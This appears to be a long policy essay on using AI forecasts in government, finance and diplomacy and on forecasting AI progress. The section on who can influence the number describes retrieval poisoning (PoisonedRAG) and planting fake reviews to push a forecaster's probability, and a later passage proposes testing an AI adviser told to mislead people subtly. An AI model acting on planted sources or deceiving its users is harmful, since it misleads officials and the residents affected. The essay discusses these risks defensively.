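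The EU's highest court, the CJEU, extended this protection to some probabilities in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the company SCHUFA. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal how it weighted her data, and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

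The flood agency and its vendor could leave the same gap, but Article 22 wouldn't close it, because a river forecast doesn't assess a person. Article 22 could apply if the agency scored householders to decide who got a flood grant. The European Commission had proposed changing the article, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change.

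The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, also covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it doesn't mention flood defences.

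Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that whether a system is high-risk depends on how directly it is linked to harm. A system that links water levels to the control of locks to protect road traffic is high-risk, and so is one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. A supervised system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid is not high-risk because its link to any harm is indirect, even though a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability. A forecast that informs a flood budget has at least as indirect a link to harm.

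Britain requires central government to publish records of its algorithmic tools, and had published 125 by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. But the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) leaves out models that support broad policy-making, and gives predicting flood risk as an example. The residents could argue that cutting one town's defences is a specific decision about a group, which the policy covers. Departments can also publish records voluntarily.

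| Rule | Decision about a person | Forecast that informs policy |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to give reasons | Covered | Covered if a court can review the decision, which excludes many budget choices |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered if fully automated and serious in effect | Not covered unless the policy scores individuals |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Covered in the listed areas, from December 2027 | Mostly not covered, apart from some safety systems |
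| UK transparency records | Covered if central government uses the tool | Usually not covered |

Intelligence forecasts are even harder for the public to examine. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that British intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and are exempt from many of the rules.

### How responsibility dissolved in Robodebt

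From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. It averaged each person's yearly earnings from tax records over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government told the person to repay the supposed overpayment and left them to disprove it. It wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

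Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method had no proper legal basis, according to a 2023 royal commission report. The proposal to the cabinet still said that no new law was needed. Ministers later said they had relied on their department. Staff no longer checked each case by hand, so often nobody had examined a debt before the letter went out. The commission could reconstruct who knew what only because emails and drafts survived.

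The flood agency could divide responsibility in the same way among the vendor, the analyst who asked the question and the minister who approved the cut. But Robodebt's claims were about the past, and a payslip could disprove one. Each victim also got a letter and could appeal. Flooded residents have no document that disproves a 3% forecast, and nobody wrote to them when the agency cut the budget. Their one possible advantage is that a forecasting system can build up a record of scored forecasts.

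### How people use a machine's advice

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

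Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph moved 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way towards the same advice when they thought it came from other people. National security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

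The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Together they suggest that an agency might trust its system too readily for years, then abandon it after one failed flood forecast, which is little evidence that the system is unreliable.

Language models add persuasive explanations to their forecasts. In a 2025 study, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Participants' accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. An official who reads a fluent forecast with 200 sources faces a similar temptation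 to accept it, although flood defences matter more to people than puzzles in an online experiment.

### Whether the human in the loop decides anything

Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision, but this doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. An official should therefore be able to improve on a good flood forecast mainly by using information the system lacks, such as the fact that a pump has been broken since spring.

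Officials also have an incentive not to overrule the system. If an official rejects the 3% forecast and spends the £2 million, there will probably be no flood, and the money will look wasted. An official who accepts the forecast can blame the system if a flood comes.

Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), a law firm's guide to the grants ruling, treats the lack of any recorded disagreement as a warning sign. That is sensible for a crude yes-or-no prompt, but officials should seldom disagree with an accurate forecaster, so a low number of overrides can't show whether they are reading its forecasts carefully. An agency could test this by occasionally inserting a forecast with a deliberate error, such as the wrong river, and counting how many officials notice before anyone acts on it.

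The official also has to judge whether a decision is fair, which a better forecast can't show. Suppose a second town has the same population and the same 3% risk, but its houses cost twice as much. Upkeep there would prevent £100 million of damage, so the threshold is 2%, and the agency would defend the richer town and abandon the poorer one. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide whether to accept that result, and the residents need a chance to object beforehand. The court in the grants case likewise found that DOGE had no power to select the grants, which would have been true even if every ChatGPT answer had been sensible.

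### Who can influence the number

A vendor can change its model without telling the agency, so that nobody can reproduce the 3% flood forecast at an inquiry a year later. It may also sell to a developer who wants to build beside the river. A government that runs its own system could adjust the instructions until the risks look acceptable. Either could change the decision without an obvious lie, because lowering the forecast from 5% to 3% is enough to reverse it.

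Outsiders can influence a machine forecast by planting material where the model will find it. In 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by a pro-Russian network of websites, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a database of millions, and the language models that searched it gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. These tests concerned facts rather than probabilities, and models have improved since, but a forecaster that searches the open web has the same weakness. Few people will have written about a small town's flood banks, so a search would find few other pages to weigh against a planted one.

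The damage depends on whether the system detects that several pages have the same author. Suppose the true risk is 30%, and a developer publishes ten reassuring "engineering reviews" under different names. If the system treats them as one source that is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the town is safe as when it is not, its forecast falls from 30% to 22%. If it treats them as ten independent sources of that strength, its forecast falls below 1%.

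An attacker needs to know roughly what the agency will ask, and public budget timetables make that easy to guess. An agency can protect important forecasts by running them a second time with only approved sources, such as river gauges and its own inspection reports. It could then investigate any forecast where the two results were far apart. The restricted version would miss some real news, so it works better as a check than as a replacement.

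### Which safeguards are worth having

Published track records are the only direct evidence of whether events that a system gives a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time. They should cover every forecast the agency requested, because a vendor could otherwise leave out its failures, and should show results for rare events separately. They will never include enough floods to settle a dispute about a single river.

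**Logged inputs** are the best evidence of who was responsible. The log should hold the exact question, the model version, copies of the pages the model read, every forecast it produced and the threshold that officials had set. Sidley notes that the court in the grants case used the prompts and outputs extensively to reconstruct how DOGE had decided. Some officials might try to avoid such scrutiny by asking awkward questions on a private phone, so the agency would need to refuse any forecast that didn't come through the official system.

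A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two systems that each miss a serious danger 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but could both miss it nearly 20% of the time if they rely on the same outdated flood map. For a flood agency, an engineer's model of the river would be a better second opinion than another language model with access to the same web pages.

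**Written reasons for departing from a forecast** discourage officials from ignoring forecasts they find inconvenient. But if officials have to write reasons only when they disagree, busy ones will agree to avoid the paperwork. JD Supra's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* advises insurance staff to record when they rely on an AI recommendation as well as when they depart from it. Public agencies should do the same for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. In the flood case, a few sentences would be enough if they explained the damage figure and why the agency trusted the 3%.

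Logging is the best place to start, because it is cheap and the other safeguards depend on it. A small change to existing transparency rules could require it. Britain, for example, could extend its transparency records to cover any forecast that a department cites as a reason for cutting a safety budget.

### Tests of people, systems and courts

An experiment with working officials could show whether human review catches bad forecasts. Researchers would give each official a set of realistic budget decisions with machine forecasts, one of which contained a serious error. One group would write down their own estimates before seeing the forecasts, a second would have to give reasons only when they disagreed with a forecast, and a third would have to give reasons whether they agreed or disagreed. With about 80 officials in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase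 from 20% to 40% in the share who caught the error. If no procedure raised that share much, governments should stop presenting human review as protection against faulty forecasts and spend the money on testing the systems.

A separate team could test how easily the forecasts can be manipulated. It would build a closed copy of the web, plant pages about real decisions in it, and measure how many pages it took to push each system's forecast across the agency's threshold. Vendors should have to pass such a test before an agency uses their forecasts for any decision that someone could profit from changing.

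Settling the legal question will take a court case in which an agency defends a rule, or the repeal of one, mainly with a machine forecast. If judges accepted a good track record and a clear threshold as sufficient explanation, agencies would have a strong reason to maintain both. If judges accepted the forecast alone, the duty to give reasons would do very little for people like the flooded residents. If they required officials to explain how the model reached 3%, agencies could hardly use language models for such decisions, because nobody can yet fully explain how one arrives at a number.

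## Who gains when some actors have better forecasts than others

A public agency may have to explain the forecasts it acts on, but a hedge fund doesn't, and it makes more money if nobody else sees its forecasts. Cheap AI forecasting could narrow the fund's advantage by giving everyone a tool nearly as good, or widen it if the best systems and data stay private. The best evidence so far comes from finance, because some investors have described their systems and what they earned with them.

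### What one hedge fund's forecaster adds

Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, published the design of its forecasting system in November 2025. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how it answers a yes-or-no question:

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each copy chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to look for next.
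2. Each copy gives a probability, and the system averages them.
3. A supervising model reads the ten explanations, finds points of disagreement, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs more searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. A forecast of 70% becomes about 81%, and one of 30% becomes about 19%.

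The supervisor's searches are essential. A supervisor that only reread the ten forecasts did worse than a plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. Searching also matters in the first step. On 64 live questions, the system's Brier score was 0.100 with search. Without search it was 0.361, which is worse than always answering 50%.

The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues then tested it on a harder set of 1,610 questions from active prediction markets on politics, economics and technology.

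| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, the model inside the system, used alone | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| About two-thirds market price and one-third AIA Forecaster | 0.106 |

The system was less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that traders had missed. If a contract trades at 60 cents and the system's forecast is 75%, the combined forecast is about 65%. A trader who buys at 60 cents can then expect to make about five cents per contract before fees. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each tested on five dates, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

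Bridgewater's AI has made money, but less than the firm's human managers. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha outpaces peers with 33% 2025 gain* reports that its AI-driven fund returned 11.9% in 2025, compared with 33% for its flagship fund, Pure Alpha, and just under 17% for the S&P 500. By November 2026, the AI was managing $4.5 billion and beating the market but trailing the firm's own managers, according to Finanzen.net's *Die KI verwaltet 4,5 Milliarden Dollar und schlägt den Markt* (2026). These returns depend on much more than the forecaster. Pure Alpha's managers also use tools from the firm's AI laboratory, so the gap doesn't show how people would do without AI.

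### How an edge disappears

The founder of Preseen, one of the forecasting companies that Alexander tried, turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This was probably not luck, since the chance of such a gain would have been at most about 1 in 57,000 if every bet had been at fair odds. But multiplying the $2 million by the same factor would have meant winning more than $100 billion, far more than other traders on Kalshi had to lose. FutureSearch told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, built so that general rises and falls in share prices cancel out, though Alexander acknowledges that this could be luck.

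A trader's profits can shrink as others get the same forecasts, even if the forecasts stay as good. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and another 1,000 at 55 cents. A trader who alone knows the right probability buys them all and expects to make $150. Even a trader with $2 million to invest can't expect to make more, because nobody is selling more contracts below 60 cents. If ten traders have the same tool, they make $15 each on average. If 40 do, they make $3.75 each, which isn't enough to cover a $5 forecast.

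Some of the 40 will then stop buying forecasts, and prices will become a little less accurate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how quickly an investor's edge fades. The edge's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is ln 2 ÷ (θ + δ), where θ is the rate at which the edge would fade without AI investors and δ is the extra decay they cause. δ grows as more investors use AI and as their systems pick up more similar signals.

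With no AI investors and a decay rate θ of 0.012 a month, an investor's edge has a half-life of about 58 months. Meng and Chen estimate that the half-life falls to 18 months if 70% of institutions use AI and their signals have a correlation of 0.6. After three years, the investor would have about 65% of the original edge left without AI investors and 25% with them. These figures come from a model and simulations rather than records of real trades, so the finding that AI use shortens the half-life is more believable than the 18-month estimate.

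Other people can benefit when traders' profits fall. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a simulated market in which prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Random traders are easy to improve on, but if the same thing happened in a real market, a ministry could read more accurate prices for free. However, similar systems may all sell at once, and Meng and Chen expect this to make markets more fragile.

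A forecasting advantage should last longer outside financial markets. A retailer with better sales forecasts than its competitors doesn't reveal them through a public price, so the competitors may take years to notice.

### What has become more equal

A small charity can now spend a few dollars on a forecast that only a rich institution could have commissioned a few years ago. General-purpose models are also catching up with specialised systems. Alexander estimated the gap at 9 to 12 months in July 2026 and about six months in November, though both figures are rough.

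Building a good forecaster doesn't take a large company. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots, including two of the top three. The best bot with public code came 11th of 173. No search service was clearly better than the others.

These hobbyists still depended on a large company. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. If OpenAI raised its prices or restricted access, all of them would have to adapt, much as Claude Fable's users did when a US export control cut off their access.

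Using a forecasting system six months behind the best hardly matters to a donor choosing a charity, but it could cost a trader the whole profit, because another trader with a better system would already have corrected the price.

### What remains unequal

Private data can matter more than the choice of model. In FutureSearch's subscriber example, even a better model could not have determined the company's size without the two sentences of private information. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* lists a database of economic and market data spanning centuries, a written record of how its investors reason, and feedback from experts, and calls these assets "irreplaceable". Governments have satellite images and intercepted messages. If rivals all use the same model, such data could become the main advantage one has over another.

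The main advantage of a large computing budget is coverage. A trading firm can watch thousands of markets around the clock, while a hobbyist may be able to afford only a few dozen. A large budget seems to add less to accuracy on any one question, because the gains from extra research shrink quickly.

AI companies also have models that nobody outside can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but skill at mathematics may not carry over to forecasting, and no public scores show whether it does. Alexander's six-month gap is only between public models and specialised systems. If the companies stopped releasing their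 best models, their own staff could have much better forecasts than everyone else, even while public tools kept improving.

Some countries can do more than others with the same forecast. Suppose every government learns that a major oil route has a 40% chance of closing. A rich country can fill its storage tanks, which pushes up the price. A poor country without storage then pays more for oil even before the route closes, and could end up worse off than if nobody had seen the forecast.

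### Bargaining with shared and secret forecasts

Better forecasts can also change whether two sides reach an agreement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why countries fight when both could avoid the losses of war by settling first. In his example, two sides can split $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning, so it is worth $30 on average. Both sides should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

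With these costs, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%. Larger disagreements can arise because war is complicated and people can draw different conclusions from the same facts. A machine forecast that both sides trusted could narrow such disagreements. It would help less when one side has secret information, such as its war plans.

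Countries also have reasons to mislead each other. They may exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. If a government announced that its secret AI put its chance of victory at 90%, nobody would believe it, because the government would have an incentive to say so even if it weren't true.

Suppose two countries, North and South, dispute a gas field worth $10 billion, and a war would cost each $2 billion.

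| Situation | North's estimate of its chance of winning | South's estimate of its chance of winning | Least North will accept | Least South will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a forecast | 80% | 65% | $6 billion | $4.5 billion | No |
| Both accept the same public forecast | 50% | 50% | $3 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| North updates its forecast using South's stolen war plans | 95% | 50% | $7.5 billion | $3 billion | No |
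| North shows South the stolen plans | 95% | 5% | $7.5 billion | Nothing | Yes |

North can't safely show South the plans, because South would change them and North's chance of winning would fall. Fearon describes a similar problem before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions. Japan had much better intelligence, and its chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but they could not reveal what they knew, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe them.

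A secret forecast can also make peace more likely. If only North saw the 50% forecast and lowered its estimate of its chance of winning from 80% to 50%, it would accept $3 billion. A deal would then be possible even if South still expected to win.

The side with better forecasts may get better terms. In Fearon's model, a state that knows exactly how little its rival will accept can demand almost all the rest. If North and South both put their chances of winning a war at 50%, and North knew that South would settle for just over $3 billion, North could take nearly $7 billion instead of $5 billion. In trade talks and takeovers, where failure does less harm than a war, unequal forecasts may lead to lopsided deals more often than to no deal.

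There is little public research on AI forecasting in military competition, and there seems to be no public evidence of how well China's armed forces forecast with AI. The closest work applies Fearon's theory to the race for advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It puts more weight on commitment problems, in which a state can't credibly promise to keep to an agreement, than on secret information. Shared forecasts would not solve commitment problems. If both sides agreed that one would dominate the other within two years, the weaker one might see a reason to attack now.

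### Sharing forecasts or keeping them secret

Public forecasts would help most in disputes like the one over the gas field, where both sides need to see the same forecast. Phillips's proposed public system could provide one, but China might not trust a forecast from an American company's model. The two governments could instead agree on a list of questions and sources, run their own models and compare the answers, which would at least show them where they disagreed.

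Open models, which anyone can download and run, would let a small country make forecasts from its secret files without sending them to a foreign company, and no supplier could cut off its access. But hostile governments and fraudsters could use the same models, and developers can't recall a model once people have copied it.

AI companies could also disclose more about their unreleased models without releasing them. An outside body could test the models on new forecasting questions and publish the scores. The companies could say whether they or their staff trade on the models' forecasts. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reports that Bridgewater wants closer oversight of companies with more than about 5% of US or world AI computing capacity, and wants regulators to interview AI companies' staff regularly about safety risks. Regulators could also ask about forecasting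 in those interviews.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A fund that had to publish its forecasts immediately would have little reason to pay for them. An intelligence agency's forecast could reveal that it had stolen a rival's plans, and a published warning could start a bank run. Publishing forecasts after the outcome is known would avoid most of these problems, but the forecasts would come too late for anyone who needed them. Publishing only accuracy scores is the best remedy to try first, because it would reveal even less and still let outsiders see how much less accurate their own forecasts are.

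### How to measure the advantage

An institution with confidential files could test how much they improve its forecasts. It would ask a general-purpose model and the best specialised system a few hundred questions, running each system once with public evidence alone and once with the files added. If the files improved accuracy much more than the better system did, cheap tools would do little to close the gap between that institution and outsiders. An independent tester could add an unreleased model to the comparison every few months. A growing lead over public models would be strong evidence that those with access to unreleased models were gaining an advantage.

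Prediction-market companies have the records to test how quickly traders with better forecasts lose their advantage. They could publish the profit per dollar staked of their most successful accounts, grouped by when each account started trading. If cheap AI forecasting is reducing that advantage, those returns should fall as more traders use it.

Researchers could test the bargaining argument by having pairs of people negotiate for real money, with a costly gamble if they failed to agree. In some pairs neither person would see a forecast, in some both would see the same one, and in some only one person would see it. With about 150 pairs in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the agreement rate from 60% to 75%. Researchers should also compare how the pairs split the money, since a one-sided forecast might make deals less equal without changing how many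 are reached. Volunteers bargaining over $100 are a poor stand-in for governments in a crisis, but if shared forecasts didn't help even volunteers reach agreement, there would be much less reason to expect such forecasts to prevent wars.

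## Whether better forecasting would make the transition to advanced AI safer

AI companies and governments may soon have to decide whether to release a dangerous model, when to pause training and what to agree with their rivals. They may have little time to think and be unable to undo a mistake. Improving these decisions even slightly could matter more than all the other uses an institution might have for machine forecasts. But people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects have forecast AI progress badly.

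### The case for improving judgement early

The researcher Lukas Finnveden sets out the main argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). "Epistemics" here means the ways in which people and institutions work out what is true. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will eventually do most of the work of finding facts, making forecasts and spreading information.
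2. Most of the risk of catastrophe comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to seize control or humanity to die out, but many powerful people underestimate the danger.
3. Better-informed people would avoid many of these errors. Finnveden says that his own estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.
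4. AI may get better at building technology sooner than it gets better at foreseeing the consequences. An engineer quickly finds out whether a program works, but nobody can quickly check a forecast that releasing it will cause a catastrophe.
5. People who want a safe transition should therefore work on AI's judgement now.

The argument that better forecasting would make the transition safer is weakest in its step from better beliefs to safer behaviour. Suppose that rushing a release would win an AI company $5 billion of business from its only rival, and would add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing each company $100 billion. The gain exceeds the company's added expected loss of $2 billion, so it rushes, and so does its rival. Their gains cancel out, but together they have raised the chance of disaster by four percentage points, which adds $4 billion to each company's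 expected losses. Perfect forecasts would not stop either company from rushing, but they could show both how much they would gain from a binding agreement to slow down.

Finnveden thinks timing matters because early habits may last. People invest more willingly in a new method while they expect it to support their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it doesn't. People with poor tools may also be unable to tell which new tools are better. He can imagine AI companies either steadily improving their models' strategic advice and sharing it with other institutions, or using their models almost entirely for technical research.

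He would avoid projects that a larger model will soon make redundant or that companies will pursue anyway for profit. His preferred projects include forecasting benchmarks, automatic question writing, forecasting teams inside AI companies, and experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth. He also suggests "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on old text and test it on what happened next. He would postpone most work with governments until the tools are better, because he expects that work to be slow.

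Researchers have built some of this since 2024, including ForecastBench and FutureSearch's question writer. A less developed idea on his list may now be more valuable. Researchers would instruct an AI adviser to mislead people as subtly as possible, then check whether those people noticed. If they didn't, officials would have little protection against a model that gave bad advice on purpose.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives another reason to start early. Once AI can do most of the research needed to build forecasting tools, anyone with enough computing power could build good ones quickly. The main difficulties would then be paying for the computing, winning users' trust and checking that the tools were accurate. Forethought recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large donors to invest, gathering data that only people can produce, and supporting open tools that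 outsiders can audit. It worries that a mediocre or slanted tool could gain people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself.

Forethought considers forecasting one of the easier cases, because people can score forecasts and a good record is easy to understand. This holds for forecasts about the next few months, but much less for a forecast that people will lose control of AI by 2045, because nobody can score that forecast in time to act on it.

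### What an AI regulator could ask

A forecast could warn of a dangerous ability before tests detect it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, and sets out how the company would reduce the risk at each. Some protections take months to prepare, so the company would benefit from knowing how likely its next model is to reach one of these levels.

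Suppose better security takes nine months to install and costs $50 million, and a model reaching the level without it would cause $500 million of harm (all figures are invented). The security is worth buying if the chance of reaching the level is above 10%. If the forecast is 5% but the true chance is 20%, the company waits, and its expected loss is $100 million instead of $50 million. The opposite mistake, a forecast of 20% when the true chance is 5%, would waste only $25 million on average. A forecaster that underestimates AI is therefore dangerous for this company even if its forecasts on other subjects are excellent. Abaluck's proposal to let machine forecasts trigger regulation is vulnerable to the same error.

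Regulators could also ask for forecasts of whether a company will publish its promised safety tests before a release, or whether a country will keep to a treaty. A published forecast about a treaty can affect whether countries stay in it. Suppose a country that stays in a treaty gains 10 points if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats, while a country that leaves gets zero. The country should stay only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above two-thirds. If both countries face these payoffs and believe a published forecast of 60%, both will leave, whereas a forecast of 80% could keep them in the treaty.

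Forecasting what a rule would do is hard, as FutureSearch's misleading forecasts about a pause in AI training showed. A regulator could more safely start with narrower questions, such as how many models a proposed limit on computing power would cover next year.

### What companies and researchers have tried

Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, according to Astral Codex Ten, which treats this as rare. The company has also made its own estimates of harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how it looked for ways the model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgement. The report calls the resulting estimates highly uncertain because there is so little past data, and suggests using them to prioritise scenarios. That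 is a sensible use, since a ranking can be helpful even if every number in it is too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute does this work more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. A grid operator could plan around a figure like this. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In one round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked how much AI would speed up AI research, because some experts think this could cause an explosion in capabilities.

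A later round shows how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The panel's forecasts implied that a regulator would have several months to prepare for three-hour tasks, but it would have had less than three weeks.

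### How far forecasters have underestimated AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions to resolve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

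If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same general improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

The superforecasters' problem was specific to AI. Over all the resolved questions, they were about as accurate as the experts. They also did not underestimate every new technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

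Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each, were even further out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. Tetlock and Karger report that their median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although that question also required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

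In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year at only 5%, according to Alexander. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved one. The company had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up".

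Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated AI progress in their own field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The best AI system matched that score about five months after the survey.

Other forecasts were close, and a few overestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecasts for that year mostly accurate. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a very rapid transition, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

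| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

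Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much the choice of forecasters can matter. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The median forecaster in Epoch's survey had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right.

### Why they were wrong

According to Alexander, some experts don't think there is a problem, because good forecasters are sometimes unlucky and unexpectedly fast progress would make them wrong on dozens of questions at once. This is a reasonable defence of the 2022 forecasts, but a weaker one of forecasts from 2026, because by then everyone had seen the earlier misses.

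Todd says his forecasts were too low because of two mistakes, which other forecasters could also correct. When AI progress sped up in 2024, he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated the importance of small rises in low benchmark scores. On the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% might forecast 6% next, when the trend implies 8%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. A company could give an AI forecaster the same advice, but if progress slowed, following the trend that closely would make its forecasts much too high.

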